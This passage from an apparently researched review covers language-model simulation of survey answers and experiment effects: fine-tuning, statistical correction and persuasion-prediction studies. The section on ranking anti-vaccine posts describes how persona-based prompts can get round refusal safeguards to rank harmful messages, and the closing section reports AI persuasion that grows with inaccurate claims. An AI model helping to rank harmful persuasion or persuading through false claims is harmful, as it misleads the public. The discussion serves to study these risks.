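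The training set had 3,229 questions from Pew's panel and covered 22 groups, each defined by one trait such as region, religion or party. For testing, the team held out the roughly 500 contentious Pew questions that Santurkar and colleagues had used, and 133 questions from the GSS, which is run by a different organisation. For the largest of the four models, the table shows how far answers would have to move along the scale for the predicted distribution to match the human one.

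| Source of the distribution | Held-out Pew questions | GSS questions |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share for every option | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama 3 70B, best prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama 3 70B after training | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Another sample of the same people | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Across the four models, training reduced the distance on the Pew questions, which the models had not seen, by 32% to 40% compared with each model's best prompt. (The abstract's figure of "up to 46%" does not match the paper's table for the best prompts.) The gain is large, but the best model was still about three times as far from the human answers as a second human sample would be.

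The improvement also extended to groups missing from the training data. SubPOP contains no age groups, yet training improved the smallest model's predictions for them about as much as for the groups it had trained on. For people aged 65 and over, the distance fell from 0.195 to 0.115. Training also made the predictions depend more on the group named in the prompt. When the prompt named the wrong level of education, the predictions got worse, and the error grew with the difference between the named level and the correct one.

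Suh and colleagues did not test combinations of traits, such as older Black women, or opinions that change over time. The training target also covers one question at a time, so it does not teach the model which answers go together. More data would help only slowly. A quarter of the training set produced 72% to 78% of the improvement, and the team estimates that 25 times as much data, or about 80,000 questions, would bring one model's distance down to 0.07. That distance would still be more than twice the human figure.

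### Training on the answers of countries

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, applied the same kind of penalty to the World Values Survey. They trained seven models on 150 questions and 46 countries, then tested them on about 60 new questions and on countries left out of training, including eight in Africa. They scored each prediction from 0 to 1, with 1 for a perfect match.

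After training, an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model scored 0.88 to 0.89 for new countries on familiar questions, but only about 0.78 on new questions. Such a model should therefore be more useful for adding a country to an existing survey than for predicting answers to a new question.

The team also checked whether the models were using the country's name, by replacing it with the name of another country chosen at random. The table gives average scores over all the tests for two versions of the same model.

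| Llama 3 8B | Before training | After training, random country named | After training, correct country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 0.613 | 0.786 | 0.823 |
| Base | 0.765 | 0.787 | 0.812 |

The instruction-tuned model gained 0.21 from fine-tuning, and 0.17 of that remained when the prompt named a random country, so most of what it learned was how people in general spread their answers over the options. The base model was already much better at this and gained only 0.05, so much of the benefit of fine-tuning may come from undoing the effects of assistant training. On new questions, the base model improved by only 0.01 to 0.02.

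The trained models also did better on a separate Pew survey of global attitudes. The instruction-tuned Llama's score rose from about 0.62 to 0.76, and it identified the most popular answer about 56% of the time, up from 46%. But all the models, trained or not, gave answers that were too similar across countries, and Cao and colleagues caution against relying on such simulations yet.

### Correcting an estimate

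Suppose a pollster has census records describing 100,000 people and has interviewed 100 others from the same population. The pollster uses a language model to simulate an answer for everyone in both groups. The simulated answers are 62% yes among the 100,000 and 60% yes among the 100 interviewees, but only 50% of the interviewees actually said yes. The model therefore overestimates the share of yes answers by about 10 points, and the corrected estimate is 62 − 10 = 52%.

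The model predicted slightly fewer yes answers among the interviewees than in the whole population, which suggests that the sample happened to contain too few people inclined to say yes. The correction therefore raises the estimate slightly above the 50% found in the interviews. It relies on the difference between the model's two predictions, so the model's overall rate of yes answers does not have to be accurate.

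Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, show how it grew out of older methods for improving survey estimates with census data. If f is the simulated answer, Y the human answer, N the number of people with only simulated answers and n the number with both, the estimate is

mean of f over the N people + mean of (Y − f) over the n people.

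Any average error in f cancels out because it appears in both parts with opposite signs. This works only if the two sets of people represent the same population and the model was not trained on the n human answers. The correction also can't fix a biased human sample. If the interviews reach too few Trump supporters, as those in the 2020 election survey did, the corrected estimate will have the same bias unless the pollster fixes it by weighting.

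The variance of the estimate, which determines its margin of error, is approximately

var(f)/N + var(Y − f)/n.

With a very large N, the first term almost disappears. What matters then is how much the gap between human and simulated answers varies from person to person. A model that is 10 points too high for everyone does no harm, because the gap doesn't vary.

If 100 interviewees split evenly on a yes/no question, the variance of their answers is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the standard error of an ordinary poll is √(0.25/100), or 5 percentage points. If the gap between their real and simulated answers has a variance of only 0.16, the standard error falls to 4 points. An ordinary poll would need 0.25/0.16 × 100, or about 156 people, to do as well.

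Poor simulated answers make the estimate worse. Suppose the model answers only yes or no, is right 52% of the time, and errs equally often in each direction. The gap is then 0 for 52% of people and either 1 or −1 for the other 48%, which gives a variance of 0.48. The standard error rises to about 7 points, so the 100 interviews give only as much precision as 52 would without the simulator. With this method, a yes/no simulator helps only if it is right more than 75% of the time.

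### Putting a weight on the simulated answers

The remedy is to multiply every simulated answer by a weight λ between 0 and 1:

λ × mean of f over the N people + mean of (Y − λf) over the n people.

At λ = 0, the estimate uses only the ordinary poll, and at λ = 1, it is the formula above. When N is very large, the best λ is the covariance of Y and f divided by the variance of f. For the simulator that is right 52% of the time, this is 0.01/0.25 = 0.04. With this λ, the standard error goes back to 5 points, so the bad simulator adds almost no error.

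With the best weight, the effective sample size (the number of interviews an ordinary poll would need for the same precision) is

n / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between human and simulated answers across people. A correlation of 0.6 turns 100 interviews into 156, but a correlation of 0.3 turns them into only 110. The researcher has to estimate the weight from the human answers, which adds some error in small samples, so a weak simulator can still do slight harm.

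The same reasoning helps a researcher decide how to divide interviews among several questions. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains that the uncertainty from the human sample depends on how much Y − λf varies. The questions where this gap varies most need the most human answers.

### Gains on real surveys

Wei and Zhu measured the gain on 46 health outcomes and 37 opinion questions from two large American surveys. They used the American Community Survey, with more than three million records, as the large set of people without answers. The table gives the average increase in effective sample size for estimating population averages.

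| Source of the predictions | Health outcomes | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical models trained on earlier years | 12.2% | 7.5% |
| Statistical models trained on the same year | 9.8% | 6.5% |
| Best language model | 2.6% | 2.8% |

A gain of 2.8% makes 1,000 interviews as informative as 1,028. The example with 156 people was therefore optimistic, at least for models given only the traits recorded in a census. The statistical models did best on outcomes closely tied to those traits, such as self-rated health, where the gain was about a third. For most social and political attitudes, it was much smaller.

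Language models are more useful for new questions, where a pollster with few interviews might get better predictions from them than from a statistical model. On self-rated health, the correlation between GPT-5-mini's predictions and people's answers was 0.44, about the same as for a statistical model trained on 1,000 people. The statistical model's correlation was 0.33 when trained on 100 people and 0.49 when trained on 5,000.

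The form of the simulated answers also affects the gain. Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, used models fine-tuned on part of a Swedish vaccination trial to improve estimates for the rest. Using the predicted probability that each person would get vaccinated increased the effective sample by 10% on average, compared with 2% when they drew a yes or no from each probability, as in an ordinary silicon sample. The draws add random noise that hides much of the information about who is more likely to get vaccinated.

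### Dividing human answers between training and correction

A researcher could also train a model and then correct its estimates. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues tested this combination on three American survey questions in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2026). One asked people to list everything they had eaten in a day, and the team calculated calories from their answers. The other two, from Pew, asked how people's standard of living compared with their parents' and how well Supreme Court justices kept politics out of their decisions.

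The team simulated answers in four ways and corrected each set with 100 human answers and a tuned weight. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the true figure.

| Source of the simulated answers | Error before correction | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on earlier rounds of the survey | 35% | 2.8% |
| Model trained on SubPOP | 86% | 3.5% |
| Prompt with demographic traits | 56% | 4.3% |
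| Personas written from people's earlier answers | 51% | 5.4% |

The SubPOP model's poor result shows how narrow the benefits of training can be. It had trained only on multiple-choice opinion questions, and its calorie estimates were off by an average of 181% of the true figure. It was also off by 45% and 33% on the two Pew questions, although its training data came from Pew. It had trained on the percentage of each group that chose each answer, but here it had to answer as individuals.

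Most of the large drop in error after correction came from the human answers. The average weights on the simulated answers were about 0.15, 0.3 and 0.05 for the three questions, and a plain average of 100 human answers would also have been fairly close to the truth. The increase in effective sample size better measures what the simulations added. It averaged less than 2% for the models trained on earlier rounds and 7% for the personas, and the best result was 14%, for personas on the food question. With the weight fixed at 1, every method did worse than the human answers alone, and the loss averaged 32% to 43%.

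Krsteski and colleagues then split 1,000 human answers to the food question between training and correction, and varied the proportions. They could not use the same answers for both, because a model's errors look too small on answers it has trained on. The error was lowest when 20% went to training and 80% to correction. Giving more to training increased the percentage gain from the simulated answers but made the final estimate less accurate. The team recommends keeping 60% to 80% for correction, but warns that the best split will vary.

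A pollster who wants a single estimate would probably do better to use all the new answers for correction and train only on older data. Moving 200 of 1,000 answers to training leaves 800 for correction, so the simulated answers must raise the effective sample by 25% just to make up for the loss. In this experiment they raised it by about 2% at most, apparently measured against the answers left for correction. Training makes more sense if the model will answer many later questions, and the team recommends it for follow-up questions.

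Researchers can also avoid the choice. To obtain the same-year results above, Wei and Zhu divided their survey into parts, trained a statistical model on all but one, predicted the answers in the remaining part, and repeated this until every person had a prediction from a model that was not trained on that person's answer. Doing the same with a language model would mean training it several times, and calculating the margin of error requires extra assumptions.

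### Experiments with human and simulated participants

The same correction works in randomized experiments. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) treats human participants as the gold standard and a model's predictions as extra observations that may or may not be informative. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka) develops the method for experiments where researchers observe outcomes for some participants and have predictions for all of them.

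Suppose a model predicts that a leaflet will raise vaccination from 50% to 62%, an effect of 12 points. Researchers then compare the predictions with real outcomes for a sample of people. The real rate is 5 points lower than predicted among those who received the leaflet and 3 points higher among those who did not. Correcting for these errors gives rates of 57% with the leaflet and 53% without it, so the estimated effect is 4 points, a third of the model's original estimate.

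*AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) recommends the even simpler method of including the model's prediction as one more variable in an ordinary regression. The paper calls this a "do no harm" approach because a useless prediction does not bias the result or make it less precise. The prediction must use only information from before the treatment. In the paper's test on a technology platform, predictions based on users' past activity added little to a measurement of the same outcome taken before the experiment.

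*Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?* (2025) adjusts the predictions differently for different kinds of participants. This improved precision in simulations based on a real trial, but results from field data are less encouraging.

Batistoni and colleagues used two completed trials that promoted COVID-19 vaccination in Sweden and Ghana. They fine-tuned four open models on related studies, on a pilot sample containing 20% of each trial's data, or on both. When trained only on the related studies, the models estimated the effect of a cash payment in Sweden at 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. The actual effect in the held-out data was 4.7 points.

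Training on the pilot made the predicted vaccination rates much more realistic, but the models also reproduced the pilot's chance errors. In the Swedish pilot, the payment appeared to raise vaccination by only 1.6 points, and the models trained on it predicted effects of 1.6 to 2.8 points. A researcher who checked only whether the simulated vaccination rates looked right would have missed these errors.

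Using the predictions to improve the trial's estimates increased the effective human sample in Sweden by up to 15%, equivalent to about 250 more people. But an ordinary regression on four survey questions about attitudes to vaccines did about as well. In Ghana, where the questionnaire had no such questions and whole villages received the same treatment, the predictions produced no detectable gain. Sampling the same number of people from more villages would have reduced the standard error by 31% to 41%, far more than any model did.

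### Small groups and individual answers

Correction is least useful for small groups, which are the ones pollsters most want help with. The n in the formula is the number of human answers from the group itself. A group that makes up 2% of the population has about 20 members in a sample of 1,000, so the standard error for an evenly split question is 11 points. A model that explains 10% of the variation in their answers lowers this to 10.6 points, about the same as interviewing two more people. Lowering it to 5 points would require a model that explains 80% of the variation.

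The researcher could instead apply the correction from the whole sample to every group, but this assumes that the model makes the same error for all of them. Suppose the model's estimate is 10 points too low for men and 4 points too high for women, and the two groups are equally large. The overall estimate is then 3 points too low, so the correction adds 3 points to each group. This makes the overall estimate right, but the estimate for men is still 7 points too low, and the error for women has grown from 4 points to 7.

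Krsteski and colleagues found a similar result on the food question. Correcting everyone by the overall error reduced the error for men from 13.9% to 8.7%, but increased it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%. The error fell for the other five groups they reported, including Mexican Americans and non-Hispanic Black people. A researcher would need enough human answers from each group to find out where the correction increased the error, and would need the same answers to correct each group separately. Interviewing more members of small groups is therefore still the most reliable remedy.

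Correction also fixes only the estimate. In the earlier example, the pollster subtracted 10 points from a percentage but left the 100,000 simulated answers unchanged. The same correction can't be applied to each answer, because an answer is either yes or no. Anyone who uses the same simulated people to calculate a different figure or ask a follow-up question has to correct the new result with human answers too.

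The food data show that an estimate can be good even when the individual answers behind it are very inaccurate. People ate about 1,770 calories a day on average. Personas gave the largest gain in precision after correction, but their answers were off by about 1,420 calories per person. Even the best model was off by 815. The correction can use predictions that are far too high or too low, as long as they are higher for people who eat more.

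### Learning a correction from other questions

Jiang and Liu (2026), in *LLM human response alignment via multi-sample debiasing*, try to correct a language model's answers without changing the model. They train a small separate program to predict human answers from the model's output. The program receives a numerical representation of the question and a set of simulated answers, such as 50 from different personas. To predict one person's answer, it also receives that person's profile and answers from eight language models.

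Existing methods usually pass on a single simulated answer or an average. Jiang and Liu keep the whole set of answers because its spread can be informative. For example, two questions might both have a simulated average of 3 out of 5, but every persona answers 3 to the first, while half answer 1 and half answer 5 to the second. The program can learn to treat these questions differently.

The table shows the average error as a share of the length of the answer scale. The first two rows cover the average answer to questions held out of training, and the last two cover individuals' answers. Twin-2K-500 is the American dataset used to build the digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested.

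| Test | Language model alone | Program without simulated answers | Program with simulated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew questions, average answer | 15.5% | 11.7% | 7.6% |
| Twin-2K-500, average answer | 13.7% | 12.6% | 6.7% |
| Pew questions, individuals | 22.3% | 17.1% | 15.7% |
| Twin-2K-500, individuals | 23.6% | 18.2% | 15.5% |

The simulated answers clearly helped predict averages. For individuals, most of the improvement came from training on human answers and would have happened without simulated ones. The individual test was also easier than predicting answers to a new question, because the program had usually seen other people's answers to the same question during training.

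Unlike rectification, this method can produce an estimate for a question that no human has answered. It assumes that the model's errors on the new question resemble its errors on old ones, which the method does not guarantee. Jiang and Liu warn that better-looking simulated answers could encourage false confidence and fabricated survey reports, and they recommend checking against new human answers before any practical use.

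## Predicting how people respond to a message

Even a perfectly corrected poll describes only what people think now. A health agency choosing between two leaflets about a vaccine needs to know which one will change more minds, and so does someone choosing which of two false rumours about it to spread. Researchers normally test this with an experiment, showing each message to a random part of a sample, showing another part nothing, and comparing the answers afterwards. A simulation can copy this procedure for very little money before any real person sees the messages.

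Predicting how a message changes opinions could be easier than predicting the opinions themselves, because some errors cancel out. Suppose 40% of a group would agree to a vaccination without a leaflet and 44% with one, while the model predicts 55% and 59%. The model is 15 points too high both times, but its predicted effect of 4 points is correct.

Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, separate these two kinds of accuracy. Sample correspondence means that the simulated people resemble the real ones in their traits and answers. Contextual correspondence means that a message changes a simulated person's answer as much as it changes the real person's:

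Y(message, model) − Y(no message, model) ≈ Y(message, human) − Y(no message, human),

where Y is the answer. They suggest that contextual correspondence may be easier to achieve, because the prompt contains the whole message but only some of the traits that make people differ.

### Seventy survey experiments

In the main test of this ability, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (*Nature*, 2026), Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues built an archive of 70 American survey experiments with nationally representative samples. The experiments had 119,330 participants and measured 469 effects. All the experiments were preregistered, meaning the researchers had filed their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only favorable results.

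The team gave GPT-4 a description of a hypothetical American, the message from one condition of an experiment, and the survey question. They did this for a representative sample of simulated people in each condition, then subtracted one condition's average answer from the other's. For example, if simulated people who read a message about wages average 3.4 on a five-point scale of support for a policy, and those who read nothing average 3.1, the predicted effect is 0.3 points. The team then compared the predicted effects with the real ones.

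The predicted and real effects were strongly correlated. In a 2024 working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had reported a correlation of 0.85 for a slightly different archive of 476 effects and 105,165 participants, which means the predictions accounted for about 72% of the variation in the real effects.

The working paper also described GPT-4 as equalling or surpassing human forecasters. The *Nature* version claims only that GPT-4's accuracy was similar to that of pooled human forecasts. Pooled forecasts are still hard to match, because averaging cancels out many individual mistakes. The economist Steve Bickley, writing about the *Nature* study, notes that combining the model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. The model and the people must therefore have made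 partly different errors.

Memorization cannot explain the result. Many of the studies were published after GPT-4's training data ended, and the correlation remained high for those that had not been posted online by then either. Most tests of simulated opinion have had weaker protection against memorization. Predictions from prominent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were also strongly correlated with the real effects.

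Evidence from other kinds of experiment supports the same conclusion but is weaker. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments, which measure what people do in everyday settings. The experiments came from well-known economics literature, so a model's training data could have included descriptions of many of them. The 78% also has to be compared with a baseline. If 70% of the experiments had found the effect the researchers expected, always predicting the expected effect would score 70%. Experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas were particularly hard to predict, and many persuasive messages concern these subjects.

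Economists can forecast a programme's effect by averaging the results of earlier studies of similar programmes. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) compared AI forecasts with such averages, predicting each earlier study from the others. The AI forecasts seemed to be more accurate. The two methods covered different sets of studies, so the paper rescaled the effects in the older studies to make the comparison fairer. Even after rescaling, the averages would have matched the AI forecasts only if the variance of the true effects in the older studies had been at least roughly 15 to 60% lower. The paper notes that a researcher who modelled one type of programme in detail could forecast more accurately than a simple average.

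Zhu and colleagues simulated small groups discussing foreign policy, using three experiments that Kertzer and colleagues had published in 2022. In the first, people chose a response to an epidemic after reading about either the lives saved or the lives lost. In the second, they judged whether a harmful military incident was deliberate. In the third, they rated a peace proposal from either their own side or the adversary. People decided alone, discussed the problem as equals, or advised a leader who made the final choice.

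GPT-4o's simulated people matched the results of all three individual experiments on whether there was a significant effect and in which direction. For groups, the direction was right in five of six comparisons. Random guessing would do at least that well about 11% of the time, so the group result is only suggestive. The model's training data also probably described these effects, since the epidemic problem is a textbook example of how wording changes choices. Zhu and colleagues recommend using such simulations to decide which treatments are worth testing on human groups, which seems reasonable given the strength of the evidence.

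### Effects of the wrong size

GPT-4 systematically overestimated the effects in the *Nature* study, by a factor of about two according to Bickley. A researcher who planned a study around a doubled estimate would recruit only a quarter of the participants needed. An agency that used it to decide whether to fund a campaign would expect twice the actual benefit.

Halving every prediction would not reliably correct the error, because its size and direction vary from one setting to another. In the five experiments that Park and colleagues simulated from demographic prompts, the typical predicted effect was 8.2 times too large. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* found the opposite error, using an archive of thousands of tests in which the website Upworthy had shown different readers different headlines for the same article. Spotify asked gpt-4o-mini how often a typical user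 would click on each headline, and the predicted effects were only 39% as large as the real ones. Halving them would have reduced that to about 20%.

The way researchers collect the answers may explain part of this. Taking the most likely answer from each persona can exaggerate the effect of a message, just as it can exaggerate the gap between two groups. If a message raises a persona's probability of answering yes from 48% to 52%, the recorded answer switches from no to yes. Simulated answers that vary too little can also inflate an effect expressed in standard deviations. A shift of 0.3 points is 0.2 standard deviations if people's answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, but 0.4 if the simulated answers have a standard deviation of 0.75. Neither mechanism explains the Upworthy result, because there the model estimated click rates directly.

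Doubling every effect does not change the order of the messages, and researchers who have some human data can correct the effect sizes with the methods in the previous section. Zhu and colleagues tried this with human samples that overrepresented certain groups, and adding the simulated predictions sometimes improved the estimate. The *Nature* team also used its archives to assess simulations for pilot testing, choosing between interventions, and identifying published effects that need replication. The last two uses depend more on the order or direction of effects than on their exact size.

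### Realistic answers do not guarantee accurate effects

A researcher who has no experimental results to compare with the simulated answers might instead check whether the answers look realistic, for example whether they have the right average and spread. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) argues against relying on this check. In the study, models from several companies received profiles containing a person's background facts and earlier questionnaire answers, and were told to answer as that person would.

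A simulation can produce realistic answers and still misestimate a message's effect, because most of the variation in people's answers has nothing to do with the message. If support for a policy ranges from 1 to 7 and a leaflet moves it by 0.1, a simulation could reproduce the whole range but get the leaflet's effect wrong by a factor of five, and the error would barely show in the distribution. In the Swedish vaccination trial, models trained on pilot data likewise gave realistic vaccination rates but reproduced the pilot's mistaken estimate of the effect.

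Training on past experiments is a promising way to improve simulations. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues collected 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments and trained models on them. In studies left out of the training, their best model's predictions were 36% more closely aligned with the distribution of human answers. This is a large improvement in realism, but the model's predictions of messages' effects may not have improved by the same amount, and it may not have become better at choosing between messages.

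### Rival messages on one topic

Megastudies are a harder test. These very large experiments compare many messages or other interventions with the same goal, such as getting people vaccinated. Ashokkumar and colleagues assembled a second archive of 15 megastudies with 606 effects, an average of about 40 per study, compared with fewer than seven in the main archive. The correlations were lower than in the main archive, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters.

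This result is more relevant to most persuasion than the one from the main archive, because persuaders usually have a fixed goal and need the best message for it. A vaccination campaign, for example, chooses among messages about vaccines, not between a message about vaccines and one about taxes.

A model's predictions can correlate highly with results across different experiments even when the model cannot rank competing messages. The invented figures below show the effects, in percentage points, of three messages about each of two topics.

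| Message | Real effect | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar tax, message A | 11 | 25 |
| Unfamiliar tax, message B | 12 | 22 |
| Unfamiliar tax, message C | 13 | 25 |
| Vaccination, message A | 1 | 5 |
| Vaccination, message B | 2 | 2 |
| Vaccination, message C | 3 | 5 |

The correlation is 0.98 across all six messages but exactly 0 within each topic. The model correctly predicts that people change their minds more readily about a tax they have never heard of than about vaccination, and this difference between topics produces nearly all of the pooled correlation. A vaccination campaign that followed the model's ranking would find messages A and C tied for first, although A is the worst and C the best. Choosing between them at random would give an average effect of 2 points, the same as choosing at random among all three messages.

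The real archives are less extreme than this, since the correlations in the megastudies were lower but not zero. Still, a correlation of 0.85 across a varied set of experiments does not show how well a model will choose among ten versions of the same leaflet.

Part of the drop may come from the human data. Rival messages often have similar effects, so chance differences between the people who saw each message make up more of the measured differences. Even a perfect forecaster of the true effects could on average reach a correlation of only about

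√[V / (V + s²)],

where V is the variance of the true effects and s is the standard error with which the experiment measures each one. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 5 points across unlike topics and the standard error is 1 point, the ceiling is 0.98. If rival messages have a standard deviation of only 1 point, it is 0.71. The low correlations in megastudies therefore understate how well both the model and the experts ranked the messages, by an amount that depends on the size of each study.

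Most organisations choose campaign messages by asking a few colleagues, and few could assemble a panel of experts for every leaflet. A model that does about as well as pooled experts and costs almost nothing would therefore improve on their usual practice, even though its ranking is poor by the standards of the main archive.

Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) note in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that researchers have little guidance on when simulated participants support valid conclusions about human behaviour. A simulation can rank 40 messages by scores with two decimal places even if it can only tell the stronger half from the weaker half. Simulating more people makes the scores more stable without making the ranking more accurate. A sensible procedure would be to discard the messages near the bottom and test several near the top on people.

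### Effects within groups and differences between them

According to Bickley, GPT-4's predictions in the *Nature* study generally worked well across demographic groups, but they were somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples.

The difference in correlation by race may come partly from noise in the human results. The experiments had an average of about 1,700 participants. If 12% were Black, that would be about 200 people, or 100 in each of two conditions. On an evenly split yes/no question, the standard error of the estimated effect would be about 7 percentage points, compared with about 3 for 1,000 white participants. Noisier human results lower the correlation even if the model predicts both groups equally well, so comparisons between groups need to allow for the noise.

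The result for Republicans needs another explanation, since American samples usually contain at least as many Democrats. It is also surprising because Pew found that models simulated Republicans' opinions less accurately, as did Shor and colleagues. The findings are compatible if a model can be wrong about Republicans' initial opinions and still predict how much a message changes them. Evidence that a model misstates a group's opinions is therefore not enough to conclude that it would fail to predict what persuades that group.

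A model may predict responses well within every group but still fail to predict how the groups differ. For example, it might make the same prediction for both political parties.

| | Real effect on Democrats | Real effect on Republicans | Predicted effect on either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Message 2 | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| Message 3 | 8 | 9 | 16 |

Message 2 works slightly better on Democrats and the other two work slightly better on Republicans, but the model predicts no difference between the parties for any of them. It therefore can't be used to tell which messages work better on one party than on the other. A table of accuracy by party would still look excellent, because the correlation is 1.00 for Democrats and 0.93 for Republicans.

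Statisticians call this kind of difference an interaction, because the effect of one thing (the message) depends on another (the party). Interactions seem much harder for models to predict than average effects, also called main effects. *The AI interviewer* cites a study in which Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4. The model recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. Interactions are also harder to replicate with people, because they need larger samples, so some of this gap may not be due to the model. Psychology experiments also often study interactions between two features of the situation, rather than differences between groups of people.

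Zhu and colleagues illustrate the same distinction with a choice worded as a loss. A simulation might correctly predict that this wording makes people take more risks on average, but fail to predict which people are most sensitive to it. The researchers therefore check separately whether traits such as age and ideology change the effect in the simulation as they do among people.

Patterns across groups may not carry over from one model to another either. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* compared results for left-leaning and right-leaning people. With the same prompting method, the contrast was significantly positive for Gemini, significantly negative for Claude, and close to zero for GPT. Changing the prompting method reduced Gemini's contrast to almost zero and made GPT's significantly positive.

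To choose one message for a whole group, a model only needs to predict the effects of messages within that group. Tailoring, which means giving different groups different messages, is useful only if the best message differs between groups, and a model can help with this only if it predicts those differences. The strong overall correlation in the *Nature* study is therefore better evidence that a simulation can find a generally persuasive message than that it can match messages to different groups.

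### Ranking anti-vaccine posts

Most of the experiments in such archives have harmless aims, but the same method could be used for harmful ones. So Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to reduce people's intention to get vaccinated against COVID-19. According to Bickley, a model may refuse to write anti-vaccine messages but still help someone identify which existing messages would do the most harm.

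The usual safeguard is to train models to refuse requests to write harmful material. This does not cover someone who uses a model to rank anti-vaccine posts by how strongly they discourage vaccination, because the posts already exist and are easy to find. The user can describe a 45-year-old mother, include one of the posts, and ask how likely she is to get vaccinated after reading it. Repeating this for a few hundred personas and a few hundred posts produces a ranking, and each prompt looks like ordinary survey research.

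Bickley concludes that safeguards need to do more than block obviously harmful prompts, and that systems may also need to stop people from using them to rank, optimise or target harmful persuasion. This would be a considerable change, because a model would have to refuse to predict a reaction as well as to write a text.

Such a rule would be hard to apply well. A health agency has good reason to ask which false rumours are likely to put most people off vaccination, because it cannot rebut them all and should start with the worst. Its prompts could be identical to those of someone planning to spread the rumours. A provider could tell them apart only by knowing who was asking and how they planned to use the answers. Refusing everyone would deprive the agency of a cheap warning system, while the other user could still test the rumours by posting them and counting the reactions.

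Open-weight models further limit what safeguards of this kind can do. Their predictions also correlated strongly with real effects in the *Nature* study, and no provider monitors the prompts when someone runs such a model on their own computer. Developers can train a model to refuse before they release it, but users can undo this with further training. Safeguards on commercial services could still slow down people with little technical skill, and the services' records could help investigators afterwards.

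The anti-vaccine test is closer to a megastudy than to the main archive, since all the posts try to shift opinion in the same direction on the same subject. The correlation of 0.85 is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would rank them. But someone spreading rumours may not need a very accurate ranking. They can post the ten that score highest and lose little if half of them fail. A health agency that sends out ten leaflets, half of which do nothing or put people off, has wasted public money and may have lost some of the public's trust.

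## Experiments on messages tailored to a person or group

Tailoring helps a persuader only if the best message differs from group to group. Many campaign professionals believe that it does, and that tailoring makes messages more persuasive. If they are wrong, even a perfect simulation of elderly widows would give a fraudster little beyond what a good general script already provides.

### How much tailoring could gain

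Suppose an agency has three leaflets and an audience split evenly between older and younger people. The invented figures below show how many percentage points each leaflet adds to the vaccination rate.

| Leaflet | Older people | Younger people | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Sending leaflet A to older people and leaflet B to younger people gives an effect of 6 points, one more than sending leaflet C to everyone. Swapping A and B reduces the effect to 2 points. If an agency picks the right leaflet for a group with probability p, its expected effect is 6p + 2(1 − p), which beats leaflet C only when p is above 75%. When the general message is this strong, tailoring can add little, and a mistake about the group loses more than that.

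A rough formula covers the case of many messages. Suppose there are k messages that work equally well on average, and that each one's effect varies from person to person with a standard deviation of τ. A persuader who picks the message with the best predicted effect for each person gains about

r × τ × c,

where r is the correlation between predicted and actual effects, and c is the expected highest value among k random draws from a standard normal distribution (0.56 for two messages, 1.54 for ten). With ten messages and a τ of 2 points, the gain is 0.6 points if r is 0.2 and 2.5 points if r is 0.8. A more faithful simulator raises r but can't change τ, so it is of little use if people respond much alike.

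### The largest test

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with a model. Conversations in which the model tried to persuade the participant lasted nine minutes on average. The team compared participants who had these conversations with a control group that did not.

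The team tried tailoring in three ways. It put the person's initial rating and written reasons in the prompt. It trained models on conversations that came with this information and nine further facts, such as age and party. It also trained a reward model, which scores possible replies so that the system can send the most promising one, to use the same information. On average, tailoring added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points. No method added more than one point in any experiment.

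Other changes made more difference.

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal information | 0.4 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the original training | 1.6 |
| Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Adding a reward model to open models | 2.3 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o | 3.5 |

Tailoring increased the persuasive effect by about 5% in relative terms, compared with up to 27% for changes to the prompt and up to 51% for further training. The most persuasive conversations contained many factual claims, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Moral reframing, which restates an argument in terms of the listener's own values, was less persuasive than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

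More persuasion tended to come with less accuracy. When the newer GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The team estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would shift opinion by 15.9 points, with 30% of the claims inaccurate. The false claims may be a by-product, since telling one model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive. A manipulator who doesn't care about accuracy could gain more from making many claims than from tailoring messages to the target.

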